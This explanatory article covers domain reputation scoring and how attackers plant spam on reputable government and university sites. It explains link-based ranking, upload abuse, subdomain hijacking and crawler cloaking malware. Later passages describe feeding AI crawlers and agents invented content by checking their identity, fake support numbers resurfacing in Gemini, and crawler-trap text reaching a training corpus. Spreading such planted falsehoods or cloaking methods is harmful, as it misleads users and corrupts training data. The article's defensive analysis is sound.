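# Domain reputation as a trust signal when reputable websites host injected spam

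## How a website earns a reputation and how its pages inherit it

Domain reputation is any score or rule that rates a whole website and applies that rating to its individual pages. Search engines, people who assemble training text for language models, and AI systems that read the web for users all use it, because rating a site once takes far less work than checking each page. *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs*, a July 2025 report by the security company ZeroFox, describes a search for a travel company's contact details in which one of the first results was a PDF on the University of Michigan's share drive containing a fake support number. Dozens of similar PDFs, for companies in several industries, had appeared on the same drive within the previous 24 hours.

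Search engine optimization (SEO) is the practice of getting pages to rank high in search results, and SEO poisoning is its use for fraud. The university's website in this case is the host site, a reputable site on which someone else's content appears. The PDFs are injected content, which an outsider placed there without the operator's editorial approval. ZeroFox thinks the scammers probably chose the site for its credibility. What they gained depends on how a site earns its reputation and which part of a web address carries it.

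### The parts of a web address

In the invented address library.example.edu/students/jlee/notes.pdf, .edu is the top-level domain. Example.edu is the registered name, which the university applied for, renews and can point at any server it likes. "Library" is a subdomain, which the holder of the registered name can create without asking anyone. Everything after the first slash is the path, which identifies the file or database entry the server should send. The domain is example.edu with all its subdomains and pages.

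Few universities manage every part of their web addresses from one office. The central IT department typically manages the registered name, the library may run its own server, and the software on that server often builds the path from the uploader's account name and file name. *URI Design and Ownership*, published by the IETF, the internet's technical standards body, treats this last step as a reasonable delegation of authority, since an owner who picks a server or an application accepts the address structure that comes with it. So if J. Lee uploads notes.pdf, Lee decides what the file contains, but its address still begins with the university's name.

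Scoring sites requires deciding where one site ends and the next begins. Common Crawl, a non-profit that crawls the web and gives away the results, merges host names into domains using the public suffix list, a shared inventory of endings such as .com, .edu and .co.uk under which people can register names. In its *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs May, June, and July 2026* (2026), this reduces 240.4 million host names to 118.0 million domains. Google's system for keeping one site from filling the top results also generally treats subdomains as part of the root domain, but it makes exceptions. Merging is convenient, but it gives a single score to everything under a domain such as example.edu, which can include a hospital, a student society and a forgotten conference website.

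### Scoring a site by its links

A link from one site to another is a rough kind of recommendation, and the simplest score counts incoming links. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, compare this count to a majority vote and note that it is easy to spam. Anyone can raise a site's score by setting up a hundred other sites that link to it.

Brin and Page (1998), in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine*, the paper that introduced Google, weighted the votes. Under their measure, PageRank, a link from an important page counts for more, and a page with many outgoing links splits its vote among them. In the version that Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, give, which works equally well for pages and for whole sites, the score of a site p is

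r(p) = α · Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N

The sum runs over every site q that links to p. The number of sites that q links to is ω(q), the number of sites in the whole graph is N, and α is a decay factor, normally 0.85. Brin and Page explain the idea with a "random surfer" who keeps clicking on links, gets bored now and then, and starts again on a random page. With α at 0.85 the surfer follows a link 85% of the time, and a site's score is its share of all visits in the long run. (Their own formula omits the division by N, which changes the scale of the scores and leaves their order alone.)

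Boldi and Vigna work from distance instead. Their harmonic centrality of a site x is

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

where the sum runs over every other site y, and d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest route from y to x. A site that links directly to x adds 1, a site two links away adds a half, and a site with no route to x adds nothing. Of the classic measures they compared, this one alone satisfied all three of their axioms, which are roughly that a node should gain from belonging to a larger group, from a denser neighbourhood and from each new incoming link.

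We can work out a site's reputation and what its pages inherit by hand, using four invented sites: a university, a newspaper, an online shop and a blog. The university links to the newspaper and to the shop, whose address a student posted on a noticeboard page. The other three sites each link only to the university, so nobody links to the blog.

For PageRank, every site starts with a fixed share of 0.15/4 = 0.0375, and the blog has nothing more than that. If U is the university's score, the newspaper and the shop each receive half of it, damped, so each has 0.0375 + 0.425U. The university collects from all three:

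U = 0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.0375 + 2 × (0.0375 + 0.425U)) = 0.1331 + 0.7225U

That gives U = 0.1331/0.2775, or about 0.480, and 0.241 each for the newspaper and the shop. Harmonic centrality is quicker to calculate. All three other sites are one link from the university, so it scores 3. The university is one link from the newspaper and the other two sites are two links from it, so the newspaper scores 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, as does the shop. The blog scores 0.

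The shop ties with the newspaper on both measures, on the strength of one student's link.

Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* describes PageRank as open to link farms, which are clusters of sites set up to link to one another, and harmonic centrality as harder to manipulate. In the mid-2026 graph, about 43.5 million domains have outgoing links. If each were three links from a popular site, that site's harmonic score would be 14.5 million. A spammer who registers 1,000 new domains and links them to a shop adds only 1,000 to the shop's harmonic score. The same farm adds 0.85 × 0.15 × 1,000/N to the shop's PageRank, where N is the number of domains in the graph. That is about 127 times the score of an average site.

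But suppose the spammer gets a single link onto the popular site. All 43.5 million domains can now reach the shop in at most four links, so it scores at least 10.9 million, three quarters of the popular site's score. Unlike PageRank, harmonic centrality doesn't divide the value of a link by the number of outgoing links on the popular site. So harmonic centrality resists link farms better than PageRank, but a spammer can still get a high score by planting one link on a reputable host.

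In two large web crawls, simple counts kept ordinary spam out of the top ranks better than PageRank did. Cui, Sparkman and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Domain Ranking in Large-Scale Web Crawls*, ranked the domains in crawls of 6.3 billion and 1 billion pages and opened the top 1,000 in a browser to check for spam. Under PageRank, more than 30 of them were spam, and at least one of those was in the top ten. Ranking by the number of incoming links cut the spam to a third or a quarter of that. Extending the count to domains two links away left one spam domain in the first crawl and two in the second, but took far more computation.

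### Vetted seeds, restricted endings and lists

PageRank gives every site the same fixed starting score. TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and colleagues designed to combat spam, gives a starting score only to "seed" sites that a person has checked. The score then spreads along links as it does in PageRank, divided among each site's links and shrinking with each step. The method relies on good pages seldom linking to bad ones. Its designers knew that spammers could get around this by posting links on unmoderated message boards, or by building a "honey pot", a useful page with hidden links to their spam, and waiting for honest sites to link to it.

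Choosing the seeds took most of the human effort. Gyöngyi and colleagues started with 31 million sites in the index of the search engine AltaVista and selected the 25,000 from which a reader could best reach the rest of the web. They dropped those that no major web directory listed, which left 7,900, then inspected the top 1,250 by hand and kept 178. Each seed had to be free of spam and controlled by a clearly identifiable authority, such as a government body, a university or a company. The researchers then sorted all sites into 20 groups by score and inspected a sample from each. Almost 20% of the sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, whereas the top five TrustRank groups had virtually none. One of the researchers judged the samples, which they acknowledge could have biased the results.

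With the university as the only seed, the four-site example comes out like this:

| Site | PageRank | Harmonic centrality | TrustRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 0.480 | 3 | 0.541 |
| Newspaper | 0.241 | 2 | 0.230 |
| Shop | 0.241 | 2 | 0.230 |
| Blog | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |

The shop still gets the same score as the newspaper, because the noticeboard link passes on as much of the university's trust as any other link does. The blog gets no trust, however good it is, because TrustRank gives none to a site that nobody links to and nobody picks as a seed. In *Topical TrustRank*, Wu, Goel and Davison add that a seed set may miss whole topics and that the method favours larger communities.

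Google appears to use something similar today. The US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), notes from its court case against Google, describes PageRank as a signal of distance from a known good source and as one input to a broader quality score.

Restricting who can register a domain ending is a cruder form of vetting. Only US government bodies can register a .gov name, and .edu names go to accredited US colleges and universities, so the ending is good evidence of who holds the address but almost no evidence of who uploaded a particular file. ZeroFox found fake contact details on subdomains of the University of Texas, Texas A&M University and Pennsylvania's state government, and concluded that scammers deliberately seek out .gov and .edu addresses. The company also claims that the AI assistants Gemini and Copilot score sources by domain, but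 offers no measurement of this.

People also compile lists of sites by hand. Brin and Page complained in 1998 that directories such as Yahoo's were subjective, expensive to maintain, slow to improve and unable to cover obscure topics. Blocklists, which name bad sites instead of good ones, are also hard to keep up to date. For example, Cui and colleagues mention a commonly used training set for spam detection that labels 222 hosts as spam in a collection of 114,000. A blocklist entry also covers a whole domain, so listing example.edu would block the university's hospital along with the fake PDF, while leaving it off would let both through.

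### Popularity, authority and accuracy

Brin and Page wrote that documents on the web can differ by orders of magnitude in "quality, popularity, and trustworthiness". These are easy to confuse once a site has a single score. Popularity is how many people visit a site or link to it. Authority is recognition from sites that are themselves recognized, or from people who compile lists. Accuracy applies to a particular statement on a particular page, and none of the methods above examines statements.

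A site can rank highly on links without earning readers' trust. In a sample of 1,000 sites, Gyöngyi and colleagues found 13 that served only as targets for banner advertisements, had no useful content, and owed their high PageRank entirely to automatic links. Common Crawl's graphs include links to images, web fonts and shared program code, so a company that supplies fonts to many websites can rank near the top without publishing any information that readers would want to check. Google keeps some measures of popularity and trustworthiness separate. The US Department of Justice notes mention a popularity signal based on Chrome browser data and a separate quality score, which they describe as a notion of trustworthiness.

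Reputable sites probably publish fewer falsehoods on average, if only because they have more to lose. It is reasonable to believe this about their own work, but not about a PDF that a stranger has put on the site.

### From the site to the page

Search engines use these scores to order results. Crawlers, the programs that fetch pages, can use them earlier, to decide how much to download from each domain. In the kind of crawler that Cui and colleagues study, the top-ranked domains get download budgets a thousand to a hundred thousand times larger than the rest, and these budgets are set before anyone has judged the pages to be downloaded.

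AI systems use web pages in three ways. One is pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, mostly web crawls. *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a single month's crawl by Common Crawl held 2.1 billion pages from 37.1 million domains, far too many for people to read. Common Crawl ranks hosts for crawling by harmonic centrality.

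A search assistant is a language model that answers a user's question from pages it retrieves, usually with citations. Bullock reports in *SEO Poisoning* that one of the fake numbers from the university PDFs resurfaced in Gemini. A browsing agent also opens pages, follows links and takes actions for the user, such as filling in a form or making a purchase.

Anyone who relies on domain reputation infers that a page on a good site is probably good too. Google's spam policies describe this as a presumption that individual pages, including new ones, match the overall quality of the domain. The inference is practical because a new page has no incoming links or visitors, so only the site has a history to judge. John Mueller of Google, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Quality Is A Site Level Signal*, said there are some signals "that we can't reliably collect on a per page basis", and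 included quality among them. The engineer in the US Department of Justice notes likewise called the quality score "largely related to the site rather than the query". Google adds that good site-wide signals do not guarantee a high rank for everything on a site, since its systems also look at each page.

The inference holds only if the operator controls what appears on the site and the pages are alike enough that knowing some of them tells you about the others. Gyöngyi and colleagues explicitly required such control for their 178 seed sites, but not for the millions of sites that would inherit trust from them. They also had to discard 22 sites from their test sample because these hosted personal pages by many editors whom no one controlled, which made it impossible to call each site as a whole good or bad. They noted that judging individual pages would avoid this problem.

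A few bad pages on a large site can matter even though they barely change its average. Suppose a university's domain has 1,000,000 pages, of which 2,000, or 0.2%, are injected. A page opened at random will be genuine 998 times in 1,000, so a reputation score that rates the domain as very good is correct on average.

People find pages by searching, though, rather than opening them at random. Suppose someone searches for casinos. Three legitimate pages match, perhaps a sociology paper on gambling, a campus policy and a news item, along with 200 of the injected pages, so about 98.5% of the 203 matches are spam. Before the search, the odds were 499 to 1 that a page was genuine. But one in ten injected pages matches the query, compared with about three in a million genuine ones. Injected pages are therefore roughly 33,000 times as likely to match, so the query selects mostly spam despite the site's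 good average.

Cleaning up helps less than one would expect. If the university deletes nine tenths of the injected pages, evenly across topics, the contaminated share of the domain falls to about 0.02%, but 20 of the 23 remaining casino matches are still spam. The domain's score can't separate the genuine matches from the spam because they all have the same score, but it can lift the injected pages above casino pages on sites without a reputation. Judging a page by its domain's reputation works well for a query about the university's admission deadlines, because the site has plenty of genuine pages on the subject and spammers have no reason to compete. It is risky for subjects that the site rarely covers and that someone can make money from.

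Third-party content is content that a site's operator did not produce, whether or not the operator allowed it. It reaches a reputable domain by four main routes. The examples come from Google's spam policies, ZeroFox, and *Dial F for Fraud*, a report by Graphika, a company that tracks online manipulation.

| Way in | How the page gets there | What fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid hosting | The operator rents out space or publishes a partner's pages | The operator has agreed to the pages but may not edit them, and they are unlike the rest of the site | Sponsored reviews of payday loans on an educational site (Google) |
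| Open posting | Anyone who can open an account, or find an upload form, adds a page | No editor sees the page before it goes live | Fake support numbers among the quotations on Goodreads, a book site (ZeroFox) |
| Intrusion | An attacker uses a security flaw to add or alter pages | The operator does not know that the page exists | Scam PDFs on 14 probably compromised sites, local government and university pages among them (Graphika) |
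| Abandoned addresses | Someone buys a registered name after its holder lets it expire | The operator in control is not the one who earned the reputation | Casino content on the former site of an elementary school (Google) |

An abandoned domain is an unusual case because its new holder may control every page, and the pages may all be alike. A check for stray or unauthorized content would then find nothing wrong. The domain's reputation is out of date because other sites' links to the school that once held it still point to the same name, and every score that counts links still includes them.

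## How spam gets onto government, university and other trusted sites

Paid hosting needs the site operator's consent, but an outsider can put spam on a site like example.edu without that consent in at least six ways. These differ mainly in how much the outsider controls, from a few words on a search page to the whole server.

### Search boxes, redirects and upload forms

Many sites have a search page that repeats the visitor's query, as in "No results for parking permits". The query is usually part of the page's address, so anyone can write an address that makes a university's server produce a page headed by an advertisement. If a search engine follows a link to that address and indexes the page, the advertisement appears in search results under the university's name. UpGuard, a security company, calls this reflected search poisoning and lists it among the ways to exploit a site with good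 search authority. The spammer controls only a phrase, and any ranking the page gets comes mostly from the domain. The site's operator is unlikely to notice because the server builds the page on request and doesn't keep it. Telling search engines not to index results pages usually stops this.

Open redirects, which UpGuard also lists, give the outsider even less control over the site. A redirect is an address that forwards the visitor somewhere else. Sites use redirects to count clicks or to return people to the right page after they log in. An open redirect forwards to any destination written into the address. The outsider controls only that destination, but the link still begins with example.edu, which may satisfy a cautious reader or a filter that checks only the domain. In the server's logs, it looks like an ordinary redirect. Site owners can prevent this by forwarding only to approved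 destinations.

A university's form for job applications or coursework has to accept files from strangers. If the software saves them in a public folder, each file gets a web address before anyone at the university has opened it. An outsider can then publish a whole document, with its own text, pictures and links, on the university's domain. Staff are unlikely to come across it, since no page on the site links to it and the form seems to work normally.

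The Drop Times' *Search-Spam Campaigns Exploit Public Uploads on Trusted Domains* cites a 2016 warning about this problem from the security team of Drupal, a widely used system for running websites. The team found that most reported cases involved Webform, an add-on for building forms, but other add-ons could expose sites the same way. In July 2025 a security blogger documented movie-themed spam files on government and education sites, some of them in folders associated with Webform or similar WordPress plugins. Each file showed a picture of a video player that led to an outside streaming site. The recommended fix is to store strangers' uploads in a private folder, delete temporary files on schedule and check public folders for anything unexpected.

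### Abandoned subdomains and expired domains

Suppose a university department runs a conference website on a rented cloud service. The cloud provider gives the site an address containing a name the department picked. The university then adds a record to the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, that points conference.example.edu to that address. After the conference, the department cancels the cloud service, but nobody deletes the DNS record. The name is now free, so a stranger can register it with the same provider and receive every visitor to conference.example.edu.

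The stranger controls everything on that subdomain without accessing a university computer. The university's main site looks the same, its own staff created the DNS record, and the conference organizers have no reason to revisit the conference site.

*Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to show that attackers were doing this in practice. In January 2020 the researchers began monitoring 1.5 million cloud-hosted domain names belonging to governments, universities, large companies and popular websites, a list that doubled over three years. Owners often change their own pages, so a change alone is weak evidence of an attack. The researchers therefore looked for the same sudden change on unrelated sites, inspected the new content by hand, and turned it into signatures for finding more cases.

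The team found 20,904 hijacks. During the three years, attackers controlled at least one subdomain at 31% of the Fortune 500 companies, and 264 of the hijacked subdomains belonged to universities. About three quarters of the hijacked pages the team collected were search spam, an estimate based on a manual check of 100 pages and a keyword search of the rest. Many hijacked sites had a maintenance notice on the front page and thousands of spam pages behind it, so an employee who visited might not have suspected anything. Over a third of the hijacks lasted more than 65 days.

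These figures are now old, and they cover mostly prominent organizations and kinds of spam for which the team had a signature. The explanation of how attackers choose their targets will probably stay accurate for longer. Every hijack the team found involved a cloud service that let customers choose their own names. The team found none in which an attacker had captured a particular numerical address, which earlier researchers had worried about, and none on Google's cloud, which assigns names at random. An attacker can claim a known name in one attempt but needs many to get a specific address. Cloud providers could therefore prevent most of these hijacks by adding random characters to the names.

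How much reputation a subdomain gets from its parent domain is less certain. Frieß and colleagues assume that it inherits the parent's reputation, but they couldn't measure the benefit because Google doesn't publish its ranking formula. They found that 98.5% of the parent domains were more than a year old and most were over ten years old, which fits the idea that hijackers want established names.

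Someone who buys an expired domain controls all its pages and subdomains and inherits the reputation it gained from old links. The purchase is generally legal. The previous holder has usually moved to a new address or closed down, so the owners of sites that still link to the domain are best placed to notice the change. A casino promoter can't register a lapsed .gov or .edu name because those endings are restricted, so the risk is greater for schools, charities and clinics that use .org or .com. The buyer can also alter a training dataset that refers to the domain's pages by address.

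### Gambling Goblin

An attacker who breaks into a site's server or content management system can edit existing pages as well as add new ones. Existing pages already have incoming links and a history, which an uploaded file lacks. The attacker can also change how the server responds to requests, in which case the operator may find nothing wrong with any page.

In September 2026, Check Point Research (2026), part of a security company, described such a campaign by a Chinese-speaking criminal group it named Gambling Goblin. The group had been breaking into Brazilian government and education websites since mid-2025. It installs a plug-in module for Apache, one of the most common web server programs.

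According to IntelFusions' *Hackers hijack Brazilian government sites to rig search* (2026), the module checks the path of every incoming request. If the path begins with one of a few prefixes, such as /card, the module acts as a reverse proxy, fetching a page from the attackers' server and passing it on as though it came from the city hall. All other requests go through to the real website. On the attackers' paths, the module also replaces a security rule that tells browsers which scripts a page may run, so that the attackers' scripts will work.

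The pages it relays imitate Google Play, the Microsoft Store and Amazon, and promote online betting. Many of their links lead to similar pages on other hijacked Brazilian sites, most of them under .gov.br. This amounts to a link farm made up of sites that had years of genuine links before attackers hijacked them.

The operator may not notice the spam because the city hall's own pages still work, nobody who works there has any reason to visit a path beginning with /card, and the spam is on another computer, so a search of the site's files won't find it. The installer also deletes the module's source code and backdates the finished file to match Apache's genuine components. IntelFusions advises administrators to compare the modules their server has loaded with those they meant to install. Removing the module may not be enough, because The Hacker News' *Malicious Apache Modules Hijack Brazilian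 Government Site Traffic to Push Betting Pages* (2026) reports that the group also installs a tool that records administrators' passwords.

The victims include a federal ministry, a state legislature and several state audit courts. *Rede chinesa invade sites '.gov.br' em fraude de apostas online* (Giraldo, 2026) reports that dozens of city halls were also hit. Check Point hadn't seen how the group first gets in, and The Hacker News found no count of compromised servers in the published material. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gambling Goblin Turns Brazilian Government Sites Into SEO Weapons* reports that Check Point has medium-to-high confidence in the link to Earth Berberoka, a group that had earlier attacked gambling sites in Asia.

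Cristine Hoepers, who manages Brazil's computer emergency team, CERT.br, told Giraldo that the team first identified sites compromised for search manipulation in December 2023 and had been notifying administrators since. She also said that Brazil's domain registry can do nothing in these cases. The president's security office said that each institution's own IT staff must carry out the repairs, and that most of the affected bodies were municipalities. A small town's IT department may therefore be responsible for keeping spam off a site that shares the reputation of .gov.br.

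In July 2026 the security company ANY.RUN found at least 20 .gov.br sites of municipalities and police forces distributing malware in a separate campaign. According to The Hacker News, the company warned that blocking such sites broadly would cut people off from government services.

### Cloaking step by step

Cloaking means showing a search engine's crawler one version of a page and human visitors another. Judging by the published descriptions, Gambling Goblin's module doesn't quite do this. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the module relays "selected visitors", but the magazine and IntelFusions describe selection only by path, so a crawler and a person who request the same address should get the same page.

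BADIIS, a malicious module for Microsoft's web server software, does cloak. Elastic Security Labs investigated it after a break-in in November 2025 and traced it to more than 1,800 servers, about 8% of them belonging to governments. The module relies on two pieces of information that normally come with a web request. The user agent is a line of text in which the visitor's program gives its name, such as Googlebot. The referer (the misspelling is official) is the address of the page from which the visitor came. A page goes from invention to fraud in four steps:

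1. A search engine's crawler asks for a genuine page. The module recognizes the crawler's name and inserts extra links near the top. Most of them lead to addresses on the same site that don't exist, and the rest to other infected sites.
2. The crawler follows one of these links. The server would normally return a "404 not found" error, but the module replaces it with a keyword-filled page from the attackers' server and reports that all is well. The search engine now has a new page to list under the host's name.
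3. A person finds that page in the search results and clicks on it. The referer shows that the visitor came from a search engine, so the module displays a loading bar and then redirects to a gambling site, pornography or a fake cryptocurrency exchange.
4. The site's owner hears a complaint and types the same address into a browser. There is no referer and no crawler's name, so the owner gets the ordinary error and may conclude that the page never existed.

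In the attack that Elastic observed, the intruders went from first access to an installed module in less than 17 minutes.

Other cloaking methods are simpler and work inside a site's own files. *Google Sees Spam, You See Your Site* (2026), by the website security company Sucuri, describes a customer who saw nothing odd on the site but found its Google results full of gambling advertisements. Attackers had added a few lines of code to the end of a legitimate file. When a visitor's name matched Googlebot, Bingbot or another listed crawler, the code printed the spam and stopped before the real page could load.

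An owner who suspects that their site shows spam only to Google can set a browser to identify itself as Googlebot and reload the site, but this doesn't always work. Sucuri's *Malware Intercepts Googlebot via IP-Verified Conditional Logic* describes malware that also checks whether the request comes from one of Google's own network addresses. If it doesn't, the malware logs "Fake GoogleBot detected" and sends the visitor to the normal home page. Owners can instead check what Google has already stored. Sucuri recommends looking regularly for unexpected pages in Google Search Console, a free service that shows owners what Google has recorded about their site.

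An earlier Brazilian campaign ran its cloaking from a central server, which the security company Hunt.io found exposed on the internet on June 27, 2025. Hunt.io's *Widespread gov.br Subdomain Abuse* (2025) describes the code. When a hijacked subdomain reported a visit from Googlebot, the server took a template copied from a real government page, filled it with six paragraphs of stitched-together news, and added nine links within the site and seven to other addresses styled like .gov.br ones. Human visitors ended up on betting and scam sites. The scripts had generated more than 630,000 addresses on .gov.br subdomains, though search engines may have indexed far fewer. Hunt.io couldn't identify how the attackers had gained access to the subdomains.

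Attackers can also hide the text without checking who is visiting. *Just Dork and Crawl* (Zagi, Digdo and Shalannanda, 2025), a study of gambling spam on Indonesian websites, found that 51.7% of the defaced pages contained text marked "do not display", which browsers load but don't show. Another 22.8% placed text thousands of pixels outside the visible screen. Every visitor receives the same file, but a crawler that reads the code picks up the hidden text.

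### Which version AI crawlers get

The crawlers that collect pages for AI companies also have names, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, but nothing in a request proves that the name is genuine, as PPC Land explains. Whether such a crawler receives spam therefore depends on the rule the attackers use. None of the investigations above tested this with an AI crawler, so the last column of this table is an inference from how each technique works.

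| Technique | Search engine's crawler | Person | AI company's crawler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded file or hijacked subdomain without cloaking | Spam | Spam | Spam |
| Hidden text (Zagi and colleagues) | Page with spam in its code | Normal-looking page | Page with spam in its code |
| Relay of chosen paths (Gambling Goblin) | Spam on those paths | Spam on those paths | Spam on those paths |
| Check of the visitor's name (BADIIS) | Spam | Redirect from search results, otherwise the normal site | Normal page or error |
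| Check of name and network address (Sucuri) | Spam, for Google only | Normal site | Normal site |

The crawler names in the BADIIS sample belong to Bing, Google and two Korean search services, Naver and Daum, and none is an AI crawler. This makes commercial sense because the attackers earn money when people click on search results, and a page in a training set brings them no clicks. The most elaborate cloaking may therefore hide spam from AI crawlers by accident, while a crude PDF in an upload folder is visible to every visitor, including AI crawlers.

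This accidental protection fails in two cases. A company that reuses its search engine's crawl for training would take in the spam version, because its crawler received that version. A search assistant that reads a search engine's stored copy would also get the spam, whereas one that opens the page itself might get a clean page or an error.

Attackers could also easily add AI crawlers to the list. webhosting.today (2026) reports that in October 2025 the security company SPLX needed only one line of code, which checked the visitor's name, to feed AI crawlers invented facts that the AI systems then repeated as true. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes a similar technique for AI agents, in which a website identifies the agent from details of its browser and shows it pages that no one else sees. Both are demonstrations by researchers that the method works, not evidence that spammers on hijacked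 government sites have adopted it.

Training data also provides some evidence. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracked pages from Nepenthes, a maze of machine-made text that site owners set up to trap AI crawlers. Common Crawl captured 53 pages of one maze during 2025. Two of the crawls used for FineWeb, a public training corpus, held 36 of those pages, and one survived the filtering. Text meant only for crawlers can therefore get into a training corpus, although filtering removed nearly all of it in this case. *Mangosteen* (2025) describes a Thai training corpus built with a filter trained specifically for gambling text. The paper didn't measure how much of that text came from hacked sites, so much of it may have come from ordinary gambling websites.

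### Counting the affected sites

UpGuard used copyright removal requests to count government and education sites hosting this spam. Spammers often use the names of performers on OnlyFans, a subscription site known mainly for adult content, to attract searches. The performers own the copyright in their material, and many pay firms to find unlicensed copies and ask Google to remove them from its results. Google publishes these requests. UpGuard started with known leak sites and performers, identified who was filing requests for the performers, used those filers' names to find more requests, and selected the ones that named government or education domains.

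By May 4, 2026, the requests covered 1,799 such domains in 77 countries, of which 1,303 belonged to education and 496 to government. They listed 629,583 page addresses. Google removed 132,266 of these, or 21%, and took no action on 466,797.

The Drop Times reported a higher number, 2,167 domains in 80 countries for the same period, citing the research as UpGuard published it on July 8, 2026. UpGuard's page now gives 1,799 and leaves out 1,477 requests, many of them specious, that the company behind the adult site Chaturbate filed in 2017. Those requests named 577 domains. If about 200 of those domains also appear in other requests, leaving the 2017 requests out would explain the whole difference, so the lower figure is probably a correction and the one to use.

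UpGuard calls the domains "compromised", which is stronger than the evidence allows. Its figure of 1,799 is best read as the number of domains that drew a copyright complaint over one kind of bait. A request shows only that someone found a search result on the domain and believed it infringed a copyright. An intruder might have created the page, but it could also be an uploaded file or a search page that repeats the query, or the complaint could be mistaken. Google's response doesn't show which, because it concerns copyright. A spam page may contain nothing a performer owns, perhaps only a name and a false promise of leaked videos. The method also misses sites whose spam is about casinos, medicines or customer support numbers.

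The trend is also hard to interpret, because abuse may well have grown but so has the number of people looking for it. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, the running total of requests rose from 14,869 to 259,224, about 17 times as many. UpGuard attributes much of this surge to the new firms that search on performers' behalf. The number of domains rose from 949 to 1,681 over the same period. The number named in a single year fell slightly in 2024, to 372, and then rose to 675 in 2025.

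In the Indonesian study, from May 27 to June 25, 2025, Zagi and colleagues used a tool that searched Google for nine gambling words on websites under .id, Indonesia's national domain. A crawler then visited the pages, counted the words and kept rechecking them. Of 453 suspicious pages, 346 on 147 websites were defaced. The word "bet" caused 60 false alarms because it also matches "between" and "beta". Two thirds of the defaced pages were on academic or government domains.

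Those pages linked to 8,837 different outside addresses on 5,930 domains. The researchers collected any outside link near the gambling words in the page's code, including links to a well-known online shop, and they note that not all of the links led to gambling.

The average reaction time was 75.3 hours, and the median was 47.4 hours. For 13% of the pages, the first cleanup took more than a week. The researchers counted a page as fixed whenever the gambling words disappeared, though they acknowledge that it might just have been unreachable at that moment. In 150 cases the words came back. One page went through 112 rounds of defacement and repair in a month, about one every six hours. An unreliable server, or cloaking that sometimes detected the crawler, seems more likely than an administrator cleaning the page that often, so the reaction times mix real repairs with technical interruptions.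 They also leave out pages that Google hadn't indexed and any time before the tool found the page.

### Who pays, and why a government address is worth more

Most of the money comes from the sites at the end of the chain. According to Frieß and colleagues, the hijackers earn a small amount for each page view, more when a visitor opens an account, and more again when the visitor spends money. Gambling suits this arrangement because one regular player can be worth a lot to a casino. Many of these casinos also can't advertise normally. Indonesia prohibits all gambling. Brazil has licensed online betting since January 2025, but Check Point didn't say whether the sites that Gambling Goblin promotes have a licence.

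The people who break into websites needn't know the people who run casinos. UpGuard describes traffic distribution systems, criminal networks that collect visitors from many hacked pages, sort them by location, device and interest, and send each to whichever scam is likely to earn the most. Other criminals sell higher rankings as a service. The Record reports on Gamshen, a server module that promotes gambling sites to Google's crawler but doesn't affect regular visitors. Researchers at the security company ESET called it "SEO fraud-as-a-service". The code that Hunt.io examined included a "Loading..." page that advertised a Telegram account with "Seo" in its name, presumably to attract customers. Break-ins can also make money in other ways. Cisco Talos, a security research team, found that UAT-8099, a group that Elastic connects to BADIIS, also collects passwords and certificates from the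 servers and packages them for possible resale.

This business depends on volume. The hijacked sites that Frieß and colleagues studied held 31,810 spam files on average, and generating another 30,000 pages costs almost nothing. If each file earned a tenth of a cent a day (an invented figure), the site would bring in about $32 a day. That comes to roughly $2,070 over 65 days, but only about $100 over the Indonesian average of 75.3 hours. Fast repairs can therefore remove most of the profit from a hijack, provided that the attacker can't get back in.

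A link from a hacked page is valuable in itself because it can raise the ranking of the site it points to. In the invented four-site example from the discussion of PageRank, the university had a score of 0.480 and linked to two sites, so each link passed on 0.85 × 0.480/2, or 0.204. The blog that nobody linked to had a score of 0.0375. If it linked only to the spammer's site, it would pass on 0.032, less than a sixth as much. But a seller who adds too many links to a hacked site can easily make each one worth less. If the university's site linked to 100 sites and its score stayed the same, each link would pass on only 0.004, and a buyer would be better off with the link from the blog.

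The prices buyers pay for links aren't visible in these campaigns, so the premium on .gov addresses has to be inferred from supply and demand. Spammers can easily register .com names in bulk but can't register .gov names, so the only supply of .gov links comes from exploited sites. Government sites have many old links from other institutions, are the sort of site that TrustRank's designers chose as seeds, and are difficult to block without disrupting public services. These factors should make a link there more expensive than one on an ordinary hacked blog.

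It is less clear that attackers target government sites in particular. Cisco Talos reports that UAT-8099 concentrates on servers with a good reputation. Elastic, studying what appears to be the same group, found victims in so many industries that it called the campaign opportunistic. Both may be right if the attackers scan for any server they can break into and then put more effort into the valuable ones. The risk to a site owner is similar either way, since a small town's website can be worth hijacking for its .gov.br address even if few people read it.

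## Paid hosting on reputable sites and the response of search engines

Paid hosting is a form of what marketers call parasite SEO, which means placing pages on a well-ranked host site so that they rank higher than they would on their own. Newspapers and magazines normally host these pages under a commercial contract, so better security won't stop the practice, and the dispute is about what a publisher may sell.

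### What publishers sell

The smallest paid-hosting deal covers a single article. *Explaining site reputation abuse* (Rijo, 2026) cites SEO practitioner Scott Moses's estimate that a placement costs from $600 to more than $2,000, depending on the host's reputation. Larger deals cover a whole section of the site. In a white-label arrangement, an outside company writes and runs the pages, while the publisher supplies its name, its design and a folder on its website. Coupon directories and "best mattress" lists are typical. Much of the money comes from affiliate links, which earn a commission when a reader clicks through and buys something.

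A company that reviews mattresses on a new domain may wait years for other sites to link to it, while the same reviews on a newspaper's domain benefit from the newspaper's reputation immediately. A few bad pages barely lower a large site's average, so the publisher can sell the use of its reputation many times before any site-wide score falls.

### Forbes Marketplace

The business magazine Forbes let a separate company, Forbes Marketplace, run several sections of forbes.com, including those on personal finance, health and home improvement. These pages ranked highly on Google for subjects on which few people would consider Forbes an authority. In the 2024 investigation *Forbes Marketplace*, the content strategist Lofgren found them ranking second for "best pet insurance", first for "best cbd gummies" and second for "how to get rid of roaches".

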